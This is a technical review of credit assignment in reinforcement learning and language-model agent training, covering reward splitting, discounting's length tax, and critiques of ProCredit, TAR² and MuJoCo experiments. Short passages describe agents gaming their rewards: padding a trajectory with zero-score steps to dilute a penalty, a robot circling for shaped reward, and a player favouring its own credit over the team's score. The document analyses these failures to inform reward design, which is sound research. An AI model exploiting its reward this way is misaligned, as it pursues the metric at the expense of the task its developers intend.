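The bias can favor a less accurate way of working. Suppose a model can rush or be careful. When it rushes, it is right half the time in 100 tokens, but otherwise it rambles on for 1,000 tokens and gets the answer wrong. When it is careful, it is right 60% of the time and always uses 400 tokens. If the group average is 0.55, a correct answer has a weight of 0.45 and a wrong one −0.55. After division by length, the average weights per thousand tokens are

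- rushing: 0.5 × 0.45/0.1 − 0.5 × 0.55/1 = 1.98
- being careful: 0.6 × 0.45/0.4 − 0.4 × 0.55/0.4 = 0.13

Training therefore pushes the model toward rushing, as it does for any group average between 0.5 and 0.6. Without the division, being careful has an average weight of +0.05 and rushing has −0.05, so training correctly pushes the model toward being careful.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* removes the division by each answer's own length. Later methods often divide by the total number of tokens in the batch instead, so every token in a batch has the same divisor. Length still has a slight effect, because an unusually long answer shrinks the update for its whole batch.

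Averaging over steps within the score can have the same effect. The reward in *SeekJudge* includes twice the average step score, and steps that score zero dilute that average. One harmful step scoring −0.15 lowers the reward by 0.10 in a three-step trajectory and by 0.01 in a thirty-step one. An agent that has already made a mistake can therefore undo most of the penalty by adding steps that score zero.

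### Discounting and the length tax

With γ below 1, a sum-preserving split no longer keeps the return the same, because the return depends on when the rewards arrive. Take a score of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9:

| | Worth over five steps | Worth over ten steps | Extra score the longer episode needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.82 | 0.65 | 26% |
| Paid at the end | 0.66 | 0.39 | 69% |

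The even split reduces the preference for short episodes without removing it. Both rows distort the original score, which is 1 in every case.

Discounting can also change which trajectory is best among those of equal length. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (Nasrin, 2026) trains an agent to edit a summary of a dataset's shape. In one version of the reward, the agent receives at each step the amount by which that step reduces the distance to a target. These rewards add up to the total reduction only without discounting.

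Suppose each step's reward is the decrease in distance to the target, the discount factor is 0.9, and the distance starts at 10. One agent leaves the distance at 10 in the first step and lowers it to 7 in the second, for a discounted return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Another lowers it to 0 and then lets it rise to 8, for a return of 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The second agent gets the higher return but ends further from the target. Nasrin suggests giving the final score as a reward at the end, or adding potential-based shaping, which includes the discount in its formula.

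Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, measured how much discounting matters. They trained language models to do tasks that span several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, a program reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete, and the turn's reward is half the change in the fraction of checks passed. A successful run gets another reward of 1 at the end. Part of each turn's weight in training comes from its reward-to-go.

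Inserting a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn, which discounts it by an extra factor of γ. The reward-to-go of every earlier turn therefore falls by (1 − γ) times the discounted value of those later rewards. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, the tax is 5% of that value for each extra turn, even if the agent used the turn to look up something it needed.

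When every attempt in a group had succeeded and γ was 0.95, the shortest attempt received the most credit in 92% to 94% of groups, depending on model size. Recalculating the credit for the same attempts with γ at 1 reduced this to between 5% and 16%.

The models learned to take fewer turns, and lost accuracy. These are the results for the model with 9 billion parameters:

| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
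|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Across all tasks, removing the discount raised success by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, where the agent can only learn which success to imitate. This lowered success from 78% to 74% at 9 billion parameters, about half the loss from discounting all groups, and made no difference at 4 billion.

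A designer may want an agent to finish quickly, since every turn takes time and costs money. The penalty for extra turns then belongs in F, where the designer can set its size. Discounting instead imposes a penalty that depends on when the rewards arrive, and this penalty is largest for the tasks that need the most steps.

### Partial credit that stays in the total

ProCredit also changes the objective on purpose. It uses the fraction of checks passed as a potential. Potential-based shaping requires the potential to be reset to zero at the end of a run, but Ma and colleagues don't do this. A run therefore scores half the fraction of checks it passed, plus 1 if it succeeds. If they cancelled the partial credit on the last turn, a failed attempt that was nearly finished would get the same total as one that had done nothing.

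Adding a reward for completion to the reward for success provably doesn't change the best policies if some policy can complete the task every time. Such a policy earns the maximum reward for both, so the two goals can't conflict. Every successful run also scores higher than every failed one.

Maximising the success rate and maximising the number of checks passed can conflict when success is uncertain. Suppose the reward is 1 for success plus 0.5 times the fraction of checks passed, and a successful attempt passes every check. A policy that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise passes no checks averages 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A second policy that succeeds only 20% of the time but otherwise passes 80% of the checks has an average completion of 84%. It averages 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.62, so training favours the second policy.

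Ma and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Each of their training tasks has a known solution and runs in a predictable environment, so the condition for the proof holds for each task on its own. But a single network trained on many tasks may be unable to solve them all, and the proof doesn't rule out the network trading some complete successes for more partial ones.

### Testing TAR²'s proof

TAR² gives each agent in a team a positive share of the score at each step. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues argue that these rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and therefore leave the best policies unchanged. An earlier version, *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), made the same claim.

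The proof assumes that γ is 1 and defines each agent's potential at step t as

Φ(s_t) = F × (the agent's shares of the score up to step t)

The change in Φ from one step to the next is then the agent's reward. (The indices are off by one step, but that is easy to fix.)

This potential depends on how the trajectory ends, so it isn't a function of the state. F is the score of the finished trajectory, and the network that computes the shares takes the final state and action as input. If a football team reaches the same position in two matches and scores in only one, the same state has two different potentials because of what the players did afterward. The theorem by Ng and colleagues doesn't cover such a potential, and neither does the extension by Forbes and colleagues, which allows a potential to depend on the past but not on future actions.

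The argument would also imply that every reward is harmless, including the one that led the bicycle-riding robot to circle, because we can write any sequence of rewards as the changes in its own running total. Potential-based shaping is harmless because its changes cancel over the episode. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that this holds even for episodes that never end, given discounting and a bounded potential. In TAR², however, the last potential is F times the agent's total share, which the agent's actions can influence. Setting it to zero, as Grześ requires, would mean taking back the agent's entire reward at the last step.

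Part of the conclusion still holds, for the simpler reason that the rewards of all the agents at all the steps add up to F. The supplement adds these rewards to the original team reward, which only multiplies the total by a constant. A learner that controlled the whole team and maximised the total would therefore also maximise the original score. This is the usual argument for sum-preserving splits, and it doesn't need a potential.

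It doesn't protect a team whose members each maximise their own reward. Suppose a player can pass or shoot:

| Action | Team score | Player's share | Player's reward | Reward with team score added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 20% | 2 | 12 |
| Shoot | 9 | 60% | 5.4 | 14.4 |

The player earns more by shooting, although the team scores more if the player passes. Whether this happens in a real game depends on the shares the network learns, but nothing in the method prevents it.

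The same example contradicts a second claim in the supplement, that TAR² leaves the direction of each agent's policy gradient unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues show that an agent's total reward is δF, where δ is the agent's share, a number between 0 and 1. This share varies from one trajectory to another, but they treat it as a constant that only shortens the gradient. Multiplying each score by a different positive number keeps its sign but can change which score is larger. In the example, following the true gradient makes passing more likely, while following the gradient of δF makes shooting more likely.

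With only one agent, δ is always 1, and the claim is correct for a learner that uses the full sum, but it can still fail for one that uses only later rewards. For example, TAR² could learn to give equal shares to the two chances to press the button, and the slope would again be +0.5 instead of −1.

Kapoor and colleagues could make the split causal by removing both the final outcome from the network's input and the scaling of the shares by their total over the episode. In their experiments, however, removing either the outcome or the scaling made training less stable and worsened the results.

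Problems with such a claim predate TAR². According to Forbes and colleagues, in 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any extra reward into potential-based form. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can change the best policy. The first action of an episode stays optimal, but later actions may not. Their replacement method preserves the best policy by removing the extra reward entirely for part of training.

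## Whether finer credit improves learning in practice

A split that preserves the original goal is worth using only if it helps the agent learn. Experiments show large gains over giving the whole score at the end, and on simulated robots, dividing the score equally among steps is enough to train an agent that otherwise learns nothing. The further gains from giving steps different amounts of credit are smaller and less certain, and few experiments vary only the credit rule.

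### Simulated robots with a delayed score

The usual test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots such as a one-legged hopper or a swimmer learn to move forward quickly. Normally the robot gets a reward at every step. Researchers withhold these rewards and pay their sum at the end of the episode, which can last 1,000 steps. Four studies of splits use this design, and each feeds its step rewards to soft actor-critic (SAC):

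| Study | Method | Compared with | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwani and colleagues | IRCR (equal credit) | SAC paid at the end, GASIL, a regression network | 5 |
| Ren and colleagues | Randomized return decomposition | IRCR, RUDDER, GASIL, LIRPG | 30 |
| Lin and colleagues | Diaster | IRCR, RUDDER, randomized return decomposition | 5 |
| Xiao and Yu | Gaussian process | SAC paid at the end, IRCR, randomized return decomposition | 5 |

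GASIL rewards the agent for behaving as it did in its best past trajectories. LIRPG learns an extra reward and keeps adjusting it to raise the real score.

Gangwani and colleagues found that SAC learned nothing useful when the whole reward came at the end. When each step received equal credit, SAC learned faster than every rival on every task. GASIL and the regression network, the two rivals that learned a reward from the scores, improved slowly, possibly because the extra network made training unstable. But the regression results came from the researchers behind an earlier paper and were missing for three of the tasks, so this was not a controlled comparison of equal and learned credit.

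SAC's failure also overstates how much an end-only reward must hurt learning. The learner used a discount factor of 0.99, so a score of 5,000 given after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.2 at the first step. Splitting the score evenly gives 5 per step, which is worth about 500 in total at the first step. SAC's critic also receives only the robot's current posture and motion, which aren't enough to determine how much reward has accumulated or when the episode will end. Some of the gain from splitting the score therefore comes from getting around the discount and the missing history. An undiscounted policy gradient weighted by the whole score would have been a stronger baseline.

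The best test of learned against equal credit is an experiment in which Ren and colleagues varied K, the number of sampled steps their network uses to predict a trajectory's score. When K is 1, the network learns roughly equal credit for every step, and larger values let it distinguish more between steps. They tried values from 1 to 128, keeping the learner and the number of steps in each training batch the same. Larger values generally did better, with little improvement beyond 64 except on the half-cheetah task, whose episodes never end early. This happened even though a larger K means fewer trajectories in each batch of 256 steps, from as many as 256 when K is 1 to only two when K is 128.

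Plain least squares also did worse on most tasks than the version that penalized uneven rewards. The most useful reward function was between equal credit and plain least squares.

Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with Diaster, which fits rewards to pieces of a trajectory. Cutting each trajectory at one or five points worked best. With no cuts, or with a cut at every step, the agents never performed acceptably. On four robots, the learned step rewards rose almost steadily with the distance the robot moved forward, so the method had roughly identified what caused the score. Diaster learned faster than the other methods on most of seven tasks, but it fell slightly behind equal credit and randomized return decomposition on one task, making a humanoid stand up. Lin and colleagues don't claim an overwhelming advantage.

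Diaster performed worse on all four tasks tested when the learner received its history-dependent rewards directly, without the second network that averages them for each state and action. The unaveraged rewards contain more information, but SAC can't use it because its critic doesn't take the history as input.

Xiao and Yu report that their Gaussian process beat equal credit and randomized return decomposition on four tasks, most clearly on the half-cheetah. They didn't compare it with Diaster. They explain in a footnote that they chose these four tasks because not every MuJoCo task suits a model of correlated rewards. The best kernel also depended on the task, and the one they used in the main comparison was the worst of three on the two-legged walker. Each update of their reward model uses four whole trajectories, or up to 4,000 steps, whereas the standard version of randomized return decomposition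 uses 256 sampled steps. The kernel may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra data.

Each of the four papers reports that its new method did best overall. That may reflect steady progress, but researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. The study by Ren and colleagues is the most convincing of the four because it has 30 runs per task and a controlled test of K.

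### Why these tests favor additive methods

In all these robot tasks, the final score is the sum of the ordinary step rewards. So some reward function of the current state and action explains every score, and the learner only has to recover it. Least squares assumes that such a function exists, but none exists for the two rooms.

The delay is also artificial, because a robot that pushes off well moves forward at once and the experimenter only withholds the reward until later. An agent that must pick up a key 500 steps before using it has a harder problem, because picking up the key brings no visible benefit at the time. A method could do well on every MuJoCo task without connecting an action to a distant consequence. Selvakumar's task, in which the first decision determines a return 50 steps later, is closer to the problem that credit assignment is meant to solve.

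On several of these tasks, the episode ends if the agent falls over, so longer episodes tend to have higher scores. IRCR's bias toward long episodes does no harm there, but it could teach the agent to delay on tasks it should finish quickly.

Gangwani and colleagues also tested IRCR outside MuJoCo. In a 50-by-50 grid, the score was the negative of the agent's distance from a goal after 150 steps, and Q-learning did better with equal credit than with the end reward. This score is additive even though it can be computed from the last state alone, since it equals the starting score plus the change in score at each step. A more demanding test used simulated rovers. The team earned a shared reward only when enough rovers gathered at the same site, with up to four required, but a rover that came close to a site also got a small reward of its own. The rovers reached more sites with equal credit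 than with the environment's sparse rewards. However, they could sense one another, so their observations contained much of the information they needed to coordinate.

Early and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without the memory state is more relevant for goals that depend on hidden history. None of the DReST experiments compared the proportional split with another split.

### Tasks with a real delay

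The 2018 paper RUDDER built small artificial tasks around long-delayed rewards, and its method learned them much faster than TD learning, Monte Carlo methods and reward shaping did. On Atari games, adding the method to PPO raised scores, most of all in games with delayed rewards. These results helped establish the idea of splitting a score, but they came two years before IRCR, so they don't show how much of the gain equal credit would have achieved.

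RUDDER later did poorly on the MuJoCo tasks, scoring below Diaster on all seven. Ren and colleagues point out that predicting a score over a long episode is hard and that RUDDER needs fresh data from the current policy. SAC learns largely from stored data, which gives an advantage to methods designed to work with it. We therefore can't tell from these results whether RUDDER's credit was worse or only poorly suited to that kind of learning.

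Li and colleagues computed Shapley credits by rerunning trajectories with some of the actions replaced, and tested the credits on three small tasks. In one task, the agent's first action determines whether winning depends on its last action or on a coin toss.

In a two-step version with random play, both branches win half the time, so the predicted score doesn't change after the first action and that action gets no credit. Shapley credit gives the first action +0.125 when the agent takes the skill branch and wins, and gives the winning last action +0.375. When the agent takes the skill branch and loses, both credits change sign. Averaged over random play, the first action's credit is zero under either method. The Shapley credits describe single trajectories better, but at the start of training they don't, on average, push the learner more strongly toward the skill branch.

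Li and colleagues nevertheless report much faster learning on this task and on a combination lock, where the agent must choose the right action at every step. They compared their method with PPO, REINFORCE, RUDDER and several methods that assign credit in hindsight, some of which never learned the tasks. The method also replays the parts of trajectories that its credits mark as important. Removing either the replay or the credits hurt performance, so the speed came from combining them.

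The method's estimates become noisier on longer locks because nearly every rerun fails. Suppose a lock has 20 steps with two choices each, and a rerun of a successful attempt replaces ten actions with random choices. The rerun opens the lock on average once in 1,024 tries, whichever ten actions it replaces, so the results carry little information about any one action.

### Checking an agent's progress after every turn

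The clearest evidence for language-model agents comes from ProCredit, in which Ma and colleagues rerun a task's final checks after every turn. They trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and ran each training method three times. They tested the agents on one set of 168 tasks in familiar apps and another of 417 tasks, some in apps the agents had never used.

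ProCredit has more information than ordinary GRPO. If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO learns nothing from the group, while ProCredit can still tell an attempt that passed two checks from one that passed none. A gain over GRPO could therefore come from knowing about partial progress, whichever turn gets the credit for it. To separate the two, Ma and colleagues also trained agents on the same total score as ProCredit but gave every turn equal credit. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

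| Apps and model size | GRPO | Best equal credit without progress | Equal credit with progress | ProCredit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 4 billion | 66.3 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 71.5 |
| Familiar, 9 billion | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| Familiar, 35 billion | 75.0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| Some new, 4 billion | 46.5 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| Some new, 9 billion | 60.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| Some new, 35 billion | 66.7 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

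Adding progress to the total score helped in four of the six comparisons with GRPO and hurt in two, while crediting progress to the turn where it happened helped in all six. Averaged over the three model sizes, ProCredit scored 3.9 points higher than equal credit with the same information in familiar apps and 3.3 points higher on the other test set. Both differences are about three standard errors, judging by the variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues also tried spreading the progress reward over individual tokens, which didn't help at any size.

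This is good evidence that the timing of credit matters, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean. With progress starting at zero, ProCredit adds the following to each turn's weight:

(total score − progress reward earned before this turn) − group average

The weight already includes the total score divided by the group's standard deviation. ProCredit adds the total score again without that division, so it also changes how strongly the agent learns from each task. Equal credit with progress includes the score only once, and this difference could explain some of the gap between the two methods.

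The gain also shrinks against better versions of equal credit, such as RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, and DAPO, which draws new attempts when a whole group fails. In familiar apps, ProCredit leads the best equal-credit method without progress information by 4.1 points for the smallest model, but by only 1.2 and 0.2 points for the larger ones. On the other test set, the leads are 3.9, 0.7 and 1.4 points. This comparison is slightly biased against ProCredit because the best of several rivals was picked after seeing the results, but it shows designers choosing a method how close a good equal-credit method comes.

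Finer credit can also make an agent much worse. GiGPO, which compares turns that start from matching states, received the same progress rewards as ProCredit. With the largest model, it completed 57.0% of tasks in familiar apps, 18 percentage points below GRPO. Ma and colleagues attribute this to GiGPO's default discount, which imposes the length tax.

ProCredit also beat GRPO with all three models in a second environment, ToolSandbox, by 2.4 to 3.6 points. But the test had only 21 tasks, each worth 4.8 points, so the result adds little to the AppWorld evidence.

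The earlier results for other language-model methods are weaker evidence. RED beat the end-only reward, but the attention-based split tested alongside it did not. SOLAR-RL had expert demonstrations that plain GRPO lacked. PaCPO beat a version of itself with shuffled credits, but by too little to rule out chance.

### Missing comparisons

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. For 42 of them, Zhang checked the full text to see what the authors had reported:

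| What the authors reported | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that credits whole trajectories | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit rule within their method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for the rival method | 19 |
| A figure for the extra cost of assigning credit | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly every paper has the right kind of comparison, but fewer than half clearly put both sides on equal terms. Seven papers repeated only the evaluation, which shows how much a finished model's results vary but not whether a second training run would produce an equally good model. In the ProCredit results, DAPO's scores in familiar apps for the smallest model had a standard deviation of 5.6 points between training runs, more than ProCredit's lead over it, so a single run of each method could easily have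 reversed their order.

The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Zhang concludes that methods can't be ranked from the published numbers, because the models, tasks and budgets differ too much. An earlier version of the survey listed reported gains but included only positive ones, and Zhang removed the list.

The most important open question is whether a fixed amount of compute is better used for more trajectories with equal credit or for better credit on fewer trajectories. Zhang found no paper that answers this systematically, and guesses that better credit helps more as trajectories get longer. Shapley credit with 16 reruns per trajectory uses 17 times as many environment steps as equal credit. Using those steps to collect 17 times as many ordinary trajectories would cut the standard error of equal credit by a factor of about four, so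 Shapley credit has to improve on that to justify the extra steps.

Finer credit can also save computation. Zhang describes CARL, which updates the model only at steps where the model's choice of action was uncertain. It performed as well as training on every step, with 72% fewer gradient updates. This does not imply an equal reduction in trajectories, which often take most of the resources when training agents.

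It is also hard to check whether credit is right, because records of past behavior may not contain the answer. Zhang proves this with an example, which we restate here using a button. Suppose an agent presses the button exactly when a hidden light is on, which is half the time, and always succeeds. It could be that pressing always works, while not pressing works only when the light is off. Pressing then raises the average chance of success from 50% to 100%. It could also be that not pressing always works, while pressing works only when the light is on. Pressing then lowers the average chance from 100% to 50%. Both possibilities produce the same records, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

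An experimenter can settle the question by restoring the exact situation and trying the other action. For a language-model agent, this means restoring the files, apps and web pages as well as the conversation. Feeding the same text back into the model doesn't always reproduce its internal state exactly, and small differences in that state can change what it writes next. Zhang therefore recommends measuring how much supposedly identical reruns differ before attributing a difference to the action.

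### Are final scores nearly as informative as step labels?

Finer feedback may matter less than it seems if final scores already contain almost all the information that step labels would. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions, learning from total scores in a fixed dataset needs at most polynomially more data, as a function of episode length, than learning from a reward at every step.

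This is surprising because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the number of choices. With 20 yes-or-no choices, random play produces the best trajectory about once in a million episodes, but it makes any given right choice in half of all episodes. If the score is a sum of step rewards, the learner can work out the value of each choice from different trajectories and combine the best choices into a trajectory it has never seen.

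The learner doesn't have to recover the true step rewards to do this. In a Markov process, once we know the current state, the route that led there doesn't affect what comes next. Suppose the fitted rewards add up to the right totals but are too high by 2 on one route to a state, so every continuation from that state must be too low by 2. The same continuations follow the other routes to that state, so those routes must also be too high by 2. The errors cancel even when the agent joins familiar pieces in a new order. In the two-room example with a visible history, the ambiguous first reward x cancels for the same reason.

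The proof assumes that the score is a sum of step rewards and that the data cover the states and actions a good policy would use. The two rooms without memory violate the first assumption. The second may not hold for a hard task at which every recorded attempt has failed, because the dataset might not contain the steps that lead to success.

Even when the conditions hold, a polynomial factor can be large. In the earlier task with ten choices between a useful and an idle action, an agent that sees every step reward needs only two trajectories, one with all the useful actions and one with all the idle ones. An agent that sees only exact totals needs eleven. With 1,000 steps, they need 2 and 1,001. This gap is within the theorem's polynomial factor, but it is large for someone paying for robot time or long agent runs. Efroni and colleagues' guarantees have a similar gap.

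The theorem also concerns how much a well-designed algorithm could learn from the data, and widely used algorithms learn less than that. GRPO, for example, moves on to new attempts after each update instead of fitting a reward function to all its past trajectories. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and step feedback in practice probably comes from these algorithmic limits. If so, splitting the score can still speed up learning without adding any information, by putting the information already in the scores into a form the learner can use.

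They also prove that a policy's advantage function can serve as the step reward. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice in the same state. If J(π) is the expected score of policy π and A^μ is the advantage function of another policy μ, then without discounting

E_π[ Σ_t A^μ(s_t, a_t) ] = J(π) − J(μ)

J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so maximising the total advantage also maximises the original score. The designer doesn't need people to label each step, but does need a good estimate of the advantage. This usually requires training a critic or running the agent many times from intermediate states, and any comparison with giving every step equal credit should count that extra training or those extra runs.
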